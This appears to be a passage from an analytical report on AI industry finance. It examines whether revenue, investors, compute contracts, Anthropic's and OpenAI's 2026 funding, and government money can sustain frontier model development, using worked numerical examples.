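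AI companies mostly charge for use, so their revenue follows the 180 percent more closely than the 30 percent. This helps explain both why revenue could grow so fast and why customers later limited their engineers' spending. Revenue that depends on activity alone can disappear when customers check what they got for their money. If agents learn to do the remaining tasks, the same spending will produce more finished work, and customers will have reason to pay for more.

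### Earning money from weaker systems

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect revenue to keep up with capability. He argued that many people are trying to build useful AI, so before anyone builds a system that transforms the economy, someone will probably have built one that is slightly worse but still very valuable. Its owners can sell it, and its success attracts investment in the next one.

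Christiano used this argument to predict what he called a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, many times the present rate. By "slow" he meant that AI's economic effects would begin earlier and build gradually, though he still expected very fast growth in the end.

One objection is that chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans built a technological civilization, which suggests that a small improvement can have an enormous effect. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. AI might also lack some essential ingredient that would, once added, immediately make a nearly worthless system powerful. Christiano thought this unlikely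 because important technologies usually have worse versions first.

Developments since 2018 support his view of the order of events. Anthropic and OpenAI were earning about $27 billion a quarter while people still set the companies' research priorities and supervised much of the work. These sales came from systems much weaker than those in forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

However, the argument doesn't show that revenue from weaker systems will cover the cost of stronger ones. Revenue can start early and still grow more slowly than costs, especially if competition pushes prices down or a system's successor is released within months.

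### The GATE model

Christiano's argument has no equations, but Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a mathematical model of a similar process for the whole economy. The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) works as a loop.

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. Together these determine "effective compute", which is the quantity of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
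2. More effective compute in training lets AI perform a larger share of the tasks in the economy. The remaining compute runs the AI that performs them.
3. Automation raises output, because AI adds to the supply of labor and people can move to tasks that AI can't yet do.
4. Higher output leaves more to invest, and the loop starts again.

A simplified example shows how strong the third step can be. Suppose that production needs every task in fixed proportions, that AI performs a share *f* of the tasks at negligible cost, and that workers spread themselves evenly over the rest. Output then rises by a factor of

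1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

Automating 20 percent of tasks raises output by 25 percent, automating half doubles it, and automating 90 percent raises it tenfold. The largest gains come last because the tasks people still do limit total output until they are automated too. GATE is less rigid than this calculation because it lets the economy partly substitute one task for another. It also includes the cost of the compute that performs the automated tasks.

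The main result of Epoch AI's GATE model is that, under its default settings, investing far more in AI than the world does now is worthwhile, and economic growth rises well above any historical rate before AI has automated every task. Each round of automation helps fund the next. If this is right, revenue limits AI development much less than premise 5 suggests, because the economy that supplies the revenue grows along with AI. The results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and Epoch AI presents GATE as a tool for exploring them.

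The link between compute and automation is the least certain of these assumptions. Nobody has measured how much training compute it would take to automate the whole economy, and plausible guesses differ by many orders of magnitude. If more compute is needed, the large gains arrive later and early investment is less attractive.

GATE also simplifies the financing problem in premise 5. In its basic form, a single planner who knows the future divides output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner doesn't have to persuade lenders and can count the whole increase in output as a return, whereas a laboratory receives only what its customers pay. To collect the $1.4 trillion from the updated version of Cahn's calculation in a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, AI companies would have to raise output by about 2.8 percent if they captured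 half the value they added, or 14 percent if they captured a tenth.

Firms also adopt AI more slowly in practice than in the model, where they start using it once it can do a task and there is enough compute to run it. In McKinsey's survey, more companies used agents, but the share reporting higher earnings did not grow. Until AI raises customers' earnings, they have to pay for it out of existing budgets, which limits how far AI revenue can grow.

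## Ordering compute before the revenue is known

A data center takes a year or two to build, so a laboratory has to order most of its compute long before it knows what customers will pay. The compute it uses in 2028 will come largely from contracts it signs in 2026 and 2027, and the models it hopes to sell by then don't exist yet.

Anthropic's costs are also much more rigid than its income. Many compute contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity. By contrast, usage-based sales made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some large customers have promised to spend a minimum amount, but others can cut their bills by using Claude less, as The Indian Express points out.

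### Amodei's case for caution

Amodei expects AI systems that amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying trillions of dollars of compute. Amodei replied with an example in which revenue keeps growing tenfold a year, from $100 billion at the end of 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If a laboratory ordered $1 trillion a year of compute on that forecast and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

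The example overstates the danger of a small error because it has the laboratory spend all its expected revenue on compute. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei described a business that spends two-thirds of its revenue on compute. At that ratio, the laboratory would order $667 billion of compute, which revenue of $800 billion would cover. The lower ratio would not protect the laboratory in his other example, where the breakthrough comes in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, because it would owe $667 billion with revenue still near $100 billion.

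Expecting faster growth doesn't let a laboratory without reserves safely order more compute. Let *R* be its present revenue and *G* the factor by which it expects revenue to grow in a year. If that growth comes a year late, revenue after a year is still *R*, so the laboratory can safely order compute worth at most *R*, however large *G* is. A larger *G* only widens the gap between that safe order and the order that would be right if the growth came on time.

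Anthropic accepts some of this risk. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic would expect to beat such a scenario about nine times in ten. If it orders too little compute, customers may go to competitors.

Patel objected that a laboratory whose AI amounted to a "country of geniuses" could use it for AI research even if customers were slow to adopt it. Amodei answered that research compute has diminishing returns. Raising research's share of total compute from 50 to 70 percent gives a laboratory only 1.4 times as much research compute, and he thought the extra money would often be better spent elsewhere. He added that a laboratory with no customers would be unable to raise money or sign contracts for the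 following year. The argument from diminishing returns holds only if returns continue to diminish once AI can do the research, which Patel doubted.

A company this cautious can still place very large orders when its revenue is growing quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. That is almost a fivefold increase, but quarterly revenue grew even faster over the same period.

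### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory has $60 billion in revenue this year and expects that to triple to $180 billion next year. It orders $120 billion of compute for next year, which would leave $60 billion for everything else. Revenue then grows by only 50%, to $90 billion, leaving the laboratory $30 billion short before it has paid any wages.

The table shows four ways to deal with the gap. The laboratory has $50 billion in reserves, and it can cancel a quarter of its compute on 90 days' notice or rent that share to someone else.

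| Response | Money found | Gap left | Compute kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw on reserves | $30 billion | none | all |
| Cancel a quarter of the compute | $22.5 billion | $7.5 billion | three-quarters |
| Rent out a quarter at 80 percent of cost | $24 billion | $6 billion | three-quarters |
| Rent out a quarter at half of cost | $15 billion | $15 billion | three-quarters |

Cancelling saves less than the full $30 billion because the laboratory still pays during the notice period. The price at which it can rent out its chips probably depends on why revenue fell short. If customers moved to a rival, the rival may need the capacity and pay well for it. If demand was weak everywhere, several laboratories would be trying to rent out chips at once, which could lower the price.

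Reserves keep the research program intact only for a while. If the contracts cost $120 billion again in the second year and revenue grows by another factor of 1.5, to $135 billion, revenue covers the compute. If revenue stays at $90 billion, the remaining $20 billion of reserves runs out after eight months. Reserves therefore protect a laboratory much better when revenue growth comes a year late than when it doesn't come at all.

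### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's amended filing of November 2, 2026, listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). About $447.5 billion of that is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes reports that another amendment, on November 10, raised the total to $900.9 billion and the part due by the end of 2030 to $451.6 billion.

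The payments are spread over 19 years, so comparing them with revenue year by year is more useful than comparing the total with cash. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is only slightly more than the $68 billion in revenue that Anthropic would receive if sales stayed at their third-quarter level. Anthropic's existing orders are therefore close to the limit *R* for that year.

Anthropic's payments under existing contracts average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If its revenue rose to the $126.9 billion that analysts expect for 2027 and then stopped growing, the payments would equal 92 percent of it. Anthropic would then need its reserves or new investors to cover much of its staff and other costs.

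The largest agreements differ greatly in how easily Anthropic can leave them. The table combines terms that Tom's Hardware collected from the October filing with changes in the November 10 version reported by TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*. SpaceXAI is SpaceX's AI subsidiary, and Nscale and Lambda supply computing infrastructure.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
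|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion in rent | five-year leases | only after a default |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion | May 2033 | only after a serious breach or for undelivered capacity |
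| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | 2034 | yes for $34.9 billion of it |

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes an earlier, confidential Anthropic prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

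Of the large contracts, SpaceXAI's is the easiest for Anthropic to leave. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, so Anthropic would pay about $9 billion during the notice period and nothing afterwards. But SpaceXAI can also cancel, and would have most reason to if compute were scarce and another buyer offered more. Lambda failed to lease a site in time, so either Lambda or Anthropic can now cancel the $34.9 billion part of their contract. Neither has given notice, and Anthropic says it doesn't currently intend to.

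Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, such as finding finance, sites or permits. Only about $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls in the first twelve months, so these clauses would help Anthropic much more in a long slump than in a short one.

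The Broadcom equipment would be the hardest to resell. It consists largely of TPUs, which are chips designed by Google. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* cites a credit analyst who considers TPUs riskier to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Under a $63 billion financing deal, Broadcom has promised to cover the shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the amount outstanding. If $10 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion. The guarantee suggests that the lenders didn't want to rely on resale value alone.

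Anthropic can also pay part of its rent to Broadcom by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes. The interest rate rises from 9 to 13 percent if the company does not meet certain revenue conditions, so this financing becomes more expensive when Anthropic is most likely to need it.

### Why the press totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. The lowest total comes from the confidential prospectus and covers six partners. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that Anthropic left the total blank in its public filing on October 26, so journalists added up the contracts themselves.

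Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments differ in what they count. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts worth $630 billion and judged that about 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, could not be cancelled. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* relays a figure from Fortune that adds $417 billion of agreements to $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031. Tom's Hardware reached $782 billion to $807 billion by adding together guaranteed minimums, upper limits and estimates.

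Anthropic's own total, published in November, isn't directly comparable with these sums because it leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments that have no fixed value, including those for the capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031. Without that reserved capacity, the sum from Tom's Hardware falls to about $657 billion, some $240 billion below the company's figure of November 2. Much of the difference probably comes from agreements mentioned but not described in the October filing.

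### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's published totals are plans, which it can revise more easily than contracts. In February 2026 it told investors it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation for a computing deal, reported by the Financial Times, put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI told investors in February its compute bill would be around $600bn*, cautions that the second figure may cover more kinds of spending, which may explain part of the 43 percent increase.

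OpenAI's forecast of its cash use over those five years fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even as the compute figure rose. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the building. Their spending doesn't appear in OpenAI's cash flow, although OpenAI will have to pay for much of the capacity later as it uses it.

The July forecast has OpenAI's revenue rising from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If it grew at a steady rate, revenue would increase about 1.77-fold a year and total $760 billion over the five years. At 1.5-fold a year, the rate in the invented example, the total would be about $475 billion. If OpenAI spent the same amount anyway, the $285 billion shortfall would roughly double the cash it needs from investors and lenders.

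### What happens to research when revenue disappoints

In the interview with Patel, Amodei said that a laboratory chooses its total compute in advance, and demand then determines how much is left for research. In his simplified example, a laboratory buys $100 billion of compute for the year, and each $50 billion of it used to serve customers brings in $150 billion of revenue. The middle row of the table shows his case, and the other two rows apply the same ratio to lower and higher demand.

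| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Result before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | +$50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | +$110 billion |

Weak customer demand gives researchers more compute at first. The laboratory has already promised to pay for the chips, so training the next model on those that customers don't need adds little cost. When demand is strong, the laboratory makes a profit but has less compute left for research.

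Anthropic's results in 2026 fit only part of this account. Amodei said in February that the company could make a profit that year if revenue grew fast enough, and it made its first operating profit in the second quarter, when sales surged. But the extra demand doesn't seem to have cut into research. Serving customers took at most 44 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent a year later, although revenue had grown fourteenfold. Amodei's example assumes that each dollar spent on serving customers brings in a fixed amount of revenue. At Anthropic, each dollar brought in far more than before, so the company could meet much of the new demand and still expand research.

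Commitments weaken the financial argument over a year or two, because a laboratory can train its next generation of models on compute it ordered before the present generation had earned back its cost. Over a longer period they strengthen the argument, because a laboratory with a $30 billion gap has to pay its existing suppliers first and will find it hard to sign new contracts. Because of the lead time, a cut in orders in 2027 would reduce its compute mainly in 2028 and 2029, so the cut might delay the generation after next without delaying the next one.

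Even the next generation's compute isn't fully secure. Some of Anthropic's suppliers need outside finance to buy chips and build sites, and the company warns that they may deliver late or not at all if that money becomes scarce or expensive. If a laboratory went bankrupt, a rival with money could rent its chips, so the bankruptcy could slow that laboratory severely but the industry much less.

The lead time also limits a laboratory whose models turn out better than expected. It can cover a shortfall for a few months with expensive short-term compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026, but only if someone else ordered spare chips a year or two earlier.

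## How far investors will pay ahead of revenue

OpenAI burned $8 billion of cash in 2025 and expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Investors keep funding it even though its earlier models have not yet repaid them. The strength of premise 4 of the financial argument therefore depends on how much investors will pay for a promised return, and for how long.

### Why investors accept years of losses

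Suppose an investor can buy 1 percent of a laboratory for $10 billion, which values the laboratory at $1 trillion. The investor imagines three outcomes after ten years.

| Outcome | Chance | Value of the laboratory | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It automates much of the world's work | 10% | $20 trillion | $2 trillion |
| It becomes a large software company | 30% | $2 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
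| It fails | 60% | nothing | nothing |

The expected value is $2.6 trillion, so the investor's 1 percent is worth $26 billion on average. An investor who wants 10 percent a year needs $10 billion to become $25.9 billion in ten years, so the price is just acceptable, even though the likeliest outcome is a total loss. More than three-quarters of the expected value comes from the 10 percent chance of the largest outcome. A loss of $40 billion next year matters little unless it changes the odds. (The example leaves out later share sales, each of which would shrink the investor's 1 percent.)

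Returns on this scale do happen. Amazon holds Anthropic notes with a principal of $6.2 billion that convert into 1.84 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that those shares were worth $152.8 billion at the offering price of $83, or about 25 times the principal. At that price, Amazon could have lost $6.2 billion on each of 23 other companies and still come out ahead.

Investors who already own part of a laboratory have a further reason to pay. If the laboratory can't afford its next model, customers may leave and existing shares may lose most of their value. An investor whose $50 billion stake would otherwise fall to $10 billion would gain by contributing anything up to $40 billion, if the money preserved the stake's value. But each investor would prefer the others to pay. OpenAI has reportedly pressed its existing investors hard to invest more.

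A large technology company may also buy shares as insurance against a rival. Google's Gemini models compete with Claude, yet Google owned 13.4 percent of Anthropic after the share offering. If customers move from Gemini to Claude, Google recovers part of the loss through its shares and the computing capacity it sells to Anthropic. It might therefore accept a lower return on that stake than an ordinary fund would.

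### What ends the funding

An investor will pay less if success becomes less likely, the potential payoff shrinks or other investments offer higher returns. In the example, if the chance of the largest outcome fell from 10 to 5 percent and the chance of failure rose by the same amount, the acceptable price for the whole company would fall from $1 trillion to about $620 billion. If instead interest rates rose and the investor wanted 12 percent a year, the price would fall to about $840 billion. Competitors with low prices would reduce the payoff because the laboratory would keep less of the value it created.

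Funding can also end because each investor relies on the next one. In the earlier example, a laboratory needs $2 billion from outsiders, then $8 billion, then $32 billion. If investors come to doubt that anyone will supply the $32 billion, they have little reason to supply the $8 billion, and those asked for the first $2 billion can foresee this. Funding can therefore stop suddenly, well before the world runs out of capital. A laboratory avoids this problem if the revenue from each model covers the cost of the next.

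### The sell-off of autumn 2026

American technology shares reached a record on October 6, 2026, and then fell for weeks. Lee reports in *Investors wipe US$2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* that the Nasdaq 100 index lost 6.4 percent, or $2.5 trillion of market value, on November 5, after the Democratic Party's victories in the midterm elections. Investors expected more opposition to data centers. Higher interest rates had already raised doubts about smaller companies that borrow to build them.

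By November 25 the Nasdaq 100 had briefly fallen 20 percent below its record, and an index of chip companies was more than 43 percent below its June peak, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder, lost 14 percent in one day. Its fall shows that a laboratory's backers can lose wealth just when the laboratory needs their money.

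The European Central Bank's half-yearly *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published during the sell-off, warns that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies. The bank thinks tighter financing or cheaper AI models could keep earnings below those expectations, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. It compares the rapid shift to borrowing with the dot-com and subprime mortgage bubbles, but doesn't call AI a bubble.

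### The cash flow of large technology companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for data centers with profits from older businesses such as advertising, shopping and cloud services. These profits depend less on investors' mood than any other private source of money, because a fall in Alphabet's share price doesn't reduce what Google earns from search advertisements.

At most of the largest cloud companies, spending on AI infrastructure exceeded operating cash flow in 2026, according to Realtid's report on the ECB's review. The companies covered part of the gap by selling more than $200 billion of bonds in the United States alone. In response, bond buyers have asked them for higher interest than other companies with the same credit rating pay, especially on long-term bonds. The money these companies can put into AI used to depend mainly on their customers. It is now more sensitive to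 credit markets, although companies this profitable can still borrow on far better terms than an AI laboratory can.

### Private rounds and OpenAI's reserves

In a private round, a company negotiates the price of new shares with a limited number of investors. There is no daily market price, so bad news tends to show up as a smaller or slower round. In September 2026, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion in October, then cut the target to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The first $11 billion arrived on November 6, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). About a month later, the total was only around $15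 billion.

*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors complained about how fast OpenAI was spending and how little they could learn about its finances. The sell-off and Anthropic's offering also hurt OpenAI. One adviser said none of their wealthy clients was interested.

Although OpenAI lowered its target to $20 billion, it might still have been able to raise $30 billion at a lower valuation. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a $20 billion round sells only about 1.6 percent of the company. At its March valuation of about $850 billion, OpenAI could raise $30 billion by selling about 3.4 percent, if enough investors wanted shares at that price. A lower price would be embarrassing before a public listing, which OpenAI has moved to the first half of 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.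 But it would hurt existing owners much less than missing a generation of models.

OpenAI can also afford to wait. It had more than $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September, cash.ch (2026) reports. It expects to use $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Even if it used all of the $45 billion after September, its reserves would last through 2027 without new money.

After that, OpenAI depends on investors again. Its July forecast put cash use for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. Subtracting the $85 billion now expected for the first two years leaves $193 billion for the last three. If OpenAI completes the $20 billion round and its reserves were close to $100 billion in September, it will enter 2028 with less than $80 billion. It would then need at least $113 billion more from investors by the end of 2030, almost as much as the $122 billion it raised in March 2026. This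 is a rough estimate, because the forecast for the later years may have changed since July.

### Anthropic's public offering

Public investors can quickly lower what they will pay after bad news. In early October, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the market fell on November 5.

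The offering nevertheless raised more than planned. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day the company settled on 980 million shares at $83. That came to $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The $93.5 billion Anthropic reported at closing includes another 147 million shares, which the underwriting banks had an option to buy.

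Published valuations of Anthropic differ by more than a third because some count only existing shares and some also count shares the company may still have to issue to employees, Amazon and others.

| Date | Price per share | Existing shares | With shares still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering, November 18 | $83.00 | $1.10 trillion | $1.51 trillion |
| First close, November 19 | $97.17 | about $1.3 trillion | about $1.8 trillion |
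| Low on November 25 | $73.85 | about $1.0 trillion | about $1.3 trillion |

The new shareholders lost money when the shares fell below the offering price, but Anthropic kept what they had paid. A lower share price affects a laboratory only when it next sells shares or pays someone with them.

Existing shareholders sold some of the shares, so Anthropic received only part of the proceeds, about $79.4 billion before the banks' option, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The option added about $12 billion and the suppliers' private purchase $26 billion, bringing Anthropic's total to roughly $117 billion.

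Anthropic already had $131.7 billion in June, most of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says it had raised by then. If its cash flow has been roughly neutral since, it now has about $250 billion. Its existing compute contracts and leases require $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and then about $117 billion a year. Its reserves would be enough to make those payments until about spring 2029, so revenue would only have to cover staff, other expenses and any new contracts.

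A sale of this size may be hard to repeat soon. The ECB's staff expected companies to raise about $212 billion through new listings in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025, and SpaceX and Anthropic account for most of the 2026 total. Proceeds were on course to exceed the dot-com peak relative to the size of the American economy. Waves of listings have often coincided with peaks in share prices, so OpenAI may be trying to list in a weaker market than Anthropic did.

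### Loans and leases

A lender earns no more than the agreed interest, however well the laboratory does. Suppose the laboratory in the first example borrowed for ten years, with interest added to the debt, and repaid only if it survived. With a 60 percent chance of losing everything, the lender would have to charge about 21 percent a year to earn 10 percent on average. Lenders therefore prefer to finance equipment, buildings and signed contracts, which keep some value if the laboratory fails.

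OpenAI has no credit rating, which makes affordable loans hard to get. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026) says rating agencies were expected to place Anthropic in the upper part of the junk range, meaning they would see a real risk of default. Lenders have similar doubts about companies that build for the laboratories. CoreWeave rents out AI chips, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18 percent during the sell-off. A company that had to borrow at that rate would need to charge much higher rents or build less.

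A laboratory with a weak credit rating can get chips through a leasing vehicle, a separate company that borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to the laboratory. The rent repays the loan. Anthropic's $63 billion deal for Broadcom equipment, which banks and investors announced in October 2026, works this way, according to Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026). Anthropic gets the chips without paying up front, but it takes on a fixed rent. A fall in its share price doesn't undo a lease that lenders have already funded, though it can make the next one more expensive or impossible.

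Such obligations can be hard for outsiders to see. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the ECB counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments off the large technology companies' balance sheets, considerably more than the debt on those balance sheets. The ECB also warns that many of the loans will outlast the useful life of the chips they paid for. At the 28 percent annual loss of value that Cottier and colleagues assumed, a chip is worth about half its price after two years and about a fifth after five.

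### Following $1 billion from Broadcom and back

Seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $0.5 billion from a subsidiary of chipmaker TSMC. Critics call this circular financing because the money can return to the companies that supplied it.

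Broadcom's part is the easiest to follow.

1. Broadcom pays Anthropic $1 billion for new shares.
2. Anthropic owes Broadcom rent for chips and uses the $1 billion to pay it.
3. Broadcom has its cash back and also owns the shares, while Anthropic has had the use of the chips.

In effect, Broadcom has exchanged the use of its chips for shares in Anthropic. It profits only if Anthropic's customers eventually pay enough to make the shares valuable, or if Broadcom can sell them to someone who expects that.

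When Anthropic pays its rent with the $42 billion of notes instead, no cash changes hands. Rijo (2026) quotes the condition in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*: "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash." Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent would grow to $1.56 billion after five years at the normal 9 percent rate, or to $1.90 billion at the 13 percent penalty rate.

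Vendor financing adds capacity if the supplier builds or installs chips that nobody would otherwise have paid for. A laboratory with good models and little cash could then train a model it otherwise could not. If chip factories are already full, the chips go to the financed laboratory instead of another customer. If the laboratory could have paid cash, the arrangement mainly moves the risk of default to the supplier. Anthropic, with over $130 billion in June, seems closest to this case, although the notes leave it more cash for other contracts.

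The suppliers' $26 billion is also only about 3 percent of Anthropic's total commitments, and would cover a little over four months of the payments due in the first year. Circular funding on this scale can't sustain the build-out for long, but it makes demand harder to judge from a supplier's sales.

Suppliers that invest in a laboratory lose a customer as well as an investment if it fails, so they may support it longer than other investors would. But their contracts often protect them. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. The seven suppliers had to buy their shares only if the public offering went ahead. Much of this money is therefore least dependable when revenue falls or public investors withdraw.

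### What earlier booms left behind

British railway shares peaked in 1845 and then collapsed, but construction did not peak until about two years later. Many shareholders had paid only part of the price of their shares and still owed the rest, so companies could keep building with money promised during the boom. Some planned lines were never built, but the finished ones carried traffic for generations. Reserves and long contracts give AI laboratories a similar delay between a fall in share prices and a fall in building.

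In the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their equipment, and lost much of the money when those customers failed. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. New owners who hadn't paid the full cost of laying the cables could then sell capacity cheaply.

An AI crash would leave behind less of lasting value, because chips age much faster than railways or cables. Buildings and power connections would last, and trained models and published methods cost almost nothing to keep. For two or three years after a crash, buyers with cash might also get modern chips at very low prices, just as the new owners of the fiber got their cables.

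### Whether lack of money has stopped a model

No leading laboratory is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a generation of models because it couldn't raise the money. OpenAI's spending rose sharply in the second half of 2026 while its funding round was shrinking. Anthropic's spending on compute also rose quickly in the third quarter.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because laboratories rarely publish their training plans, and one that was short of money would have good reason to give another explanation for a delay. Laboratories also order compute so far ahead that the sell-off is very unlikely to have affected the models of 2026.

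Smaller developers have given up for lack of money. Adept, an American start-up that had set out to train its own general models, dropped the plan in 2024, when several of its founders and other staff moved to Amazon. The company said that continuing would have required it to devote much of its attention to fundraising. Adept's lack of money removed one competitor but did not stop the next generation of models, because better-funded companies went on building larger ones.

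## Governments as funders of frontier models

A private investor stops paying when a laboratory no longer looks likely to earn a return. A government can keep paying, because it may want a powerful model for security or prestige, and it can raise the money through taxes and borrowing. The American government never expected the atomic bomb to pay for itself. Premise 4 of the financial argument, that outside funders want a return, doesn't hold for money that a state spends for these reasons.

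A government would not have to pay the full cost of a frontier model. If the next generation of models costs $100 billion and customers provide $70 billion, a government can keep it on schedule by paying the remaining $30 billion.

### Five forms of state money

| Form | Case | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and procurement | AI chips for American spy agencies | $9 billion |
| Loans and guarantees | Defense Department loan to Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker | $620 million |
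| Equity stakes | American government's stake of about 10 percent in Intel | up to $8.9 billion |
| Sovereign wealth investment | Shares in xAI for Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's state fund | $3 billion |
| National project | Falcon 180B, a model trained by a state institute in Abu Dhabi | about 7 million chip-hours |

A government that lends to a laboratory expects interest, and a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a country's savings, expects its shares to rise in value. Both may wait longer than private investors would, but they still need the laboratory to make money eventually. Grants and national projects don't have to earn a financial return.

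Government procurement helps AI laboratories less than the size of the budgets suggests. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reports that the White House approved the spy agencies' $9 billion request in May 2026. The agencies want chips to run the latest models, so the money goes mainly to hardware makers. Federal contracts account for less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*. A few days after the approval, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), urged Congress to secure a lasting supply of "strategic compute", comparing it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. That compute would also run models for the government rather than train new ones.

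Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* lists the loan to Vulcan Elements among dozens of federal deals. The loan supports a materials supplier and benefits AI laboratories only indirectly. The Intel deal added little new money because the government had already awarded Intel most of the sum under earlier programs. The government took shares in exchange for paying it.

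Falcon 180B, released by Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute in September 2023, is a small example of a state training its own model. Its 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens of training text imply about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The institute rented the chips from Amazon. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $14 million.

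### The dispute over a federal backstop

In early November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that a federal "backstop" could help attract investment in data centers (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*, 2025). Many people took this as a request for loan guarantees, under which the government repays lenders if the borrower can't.

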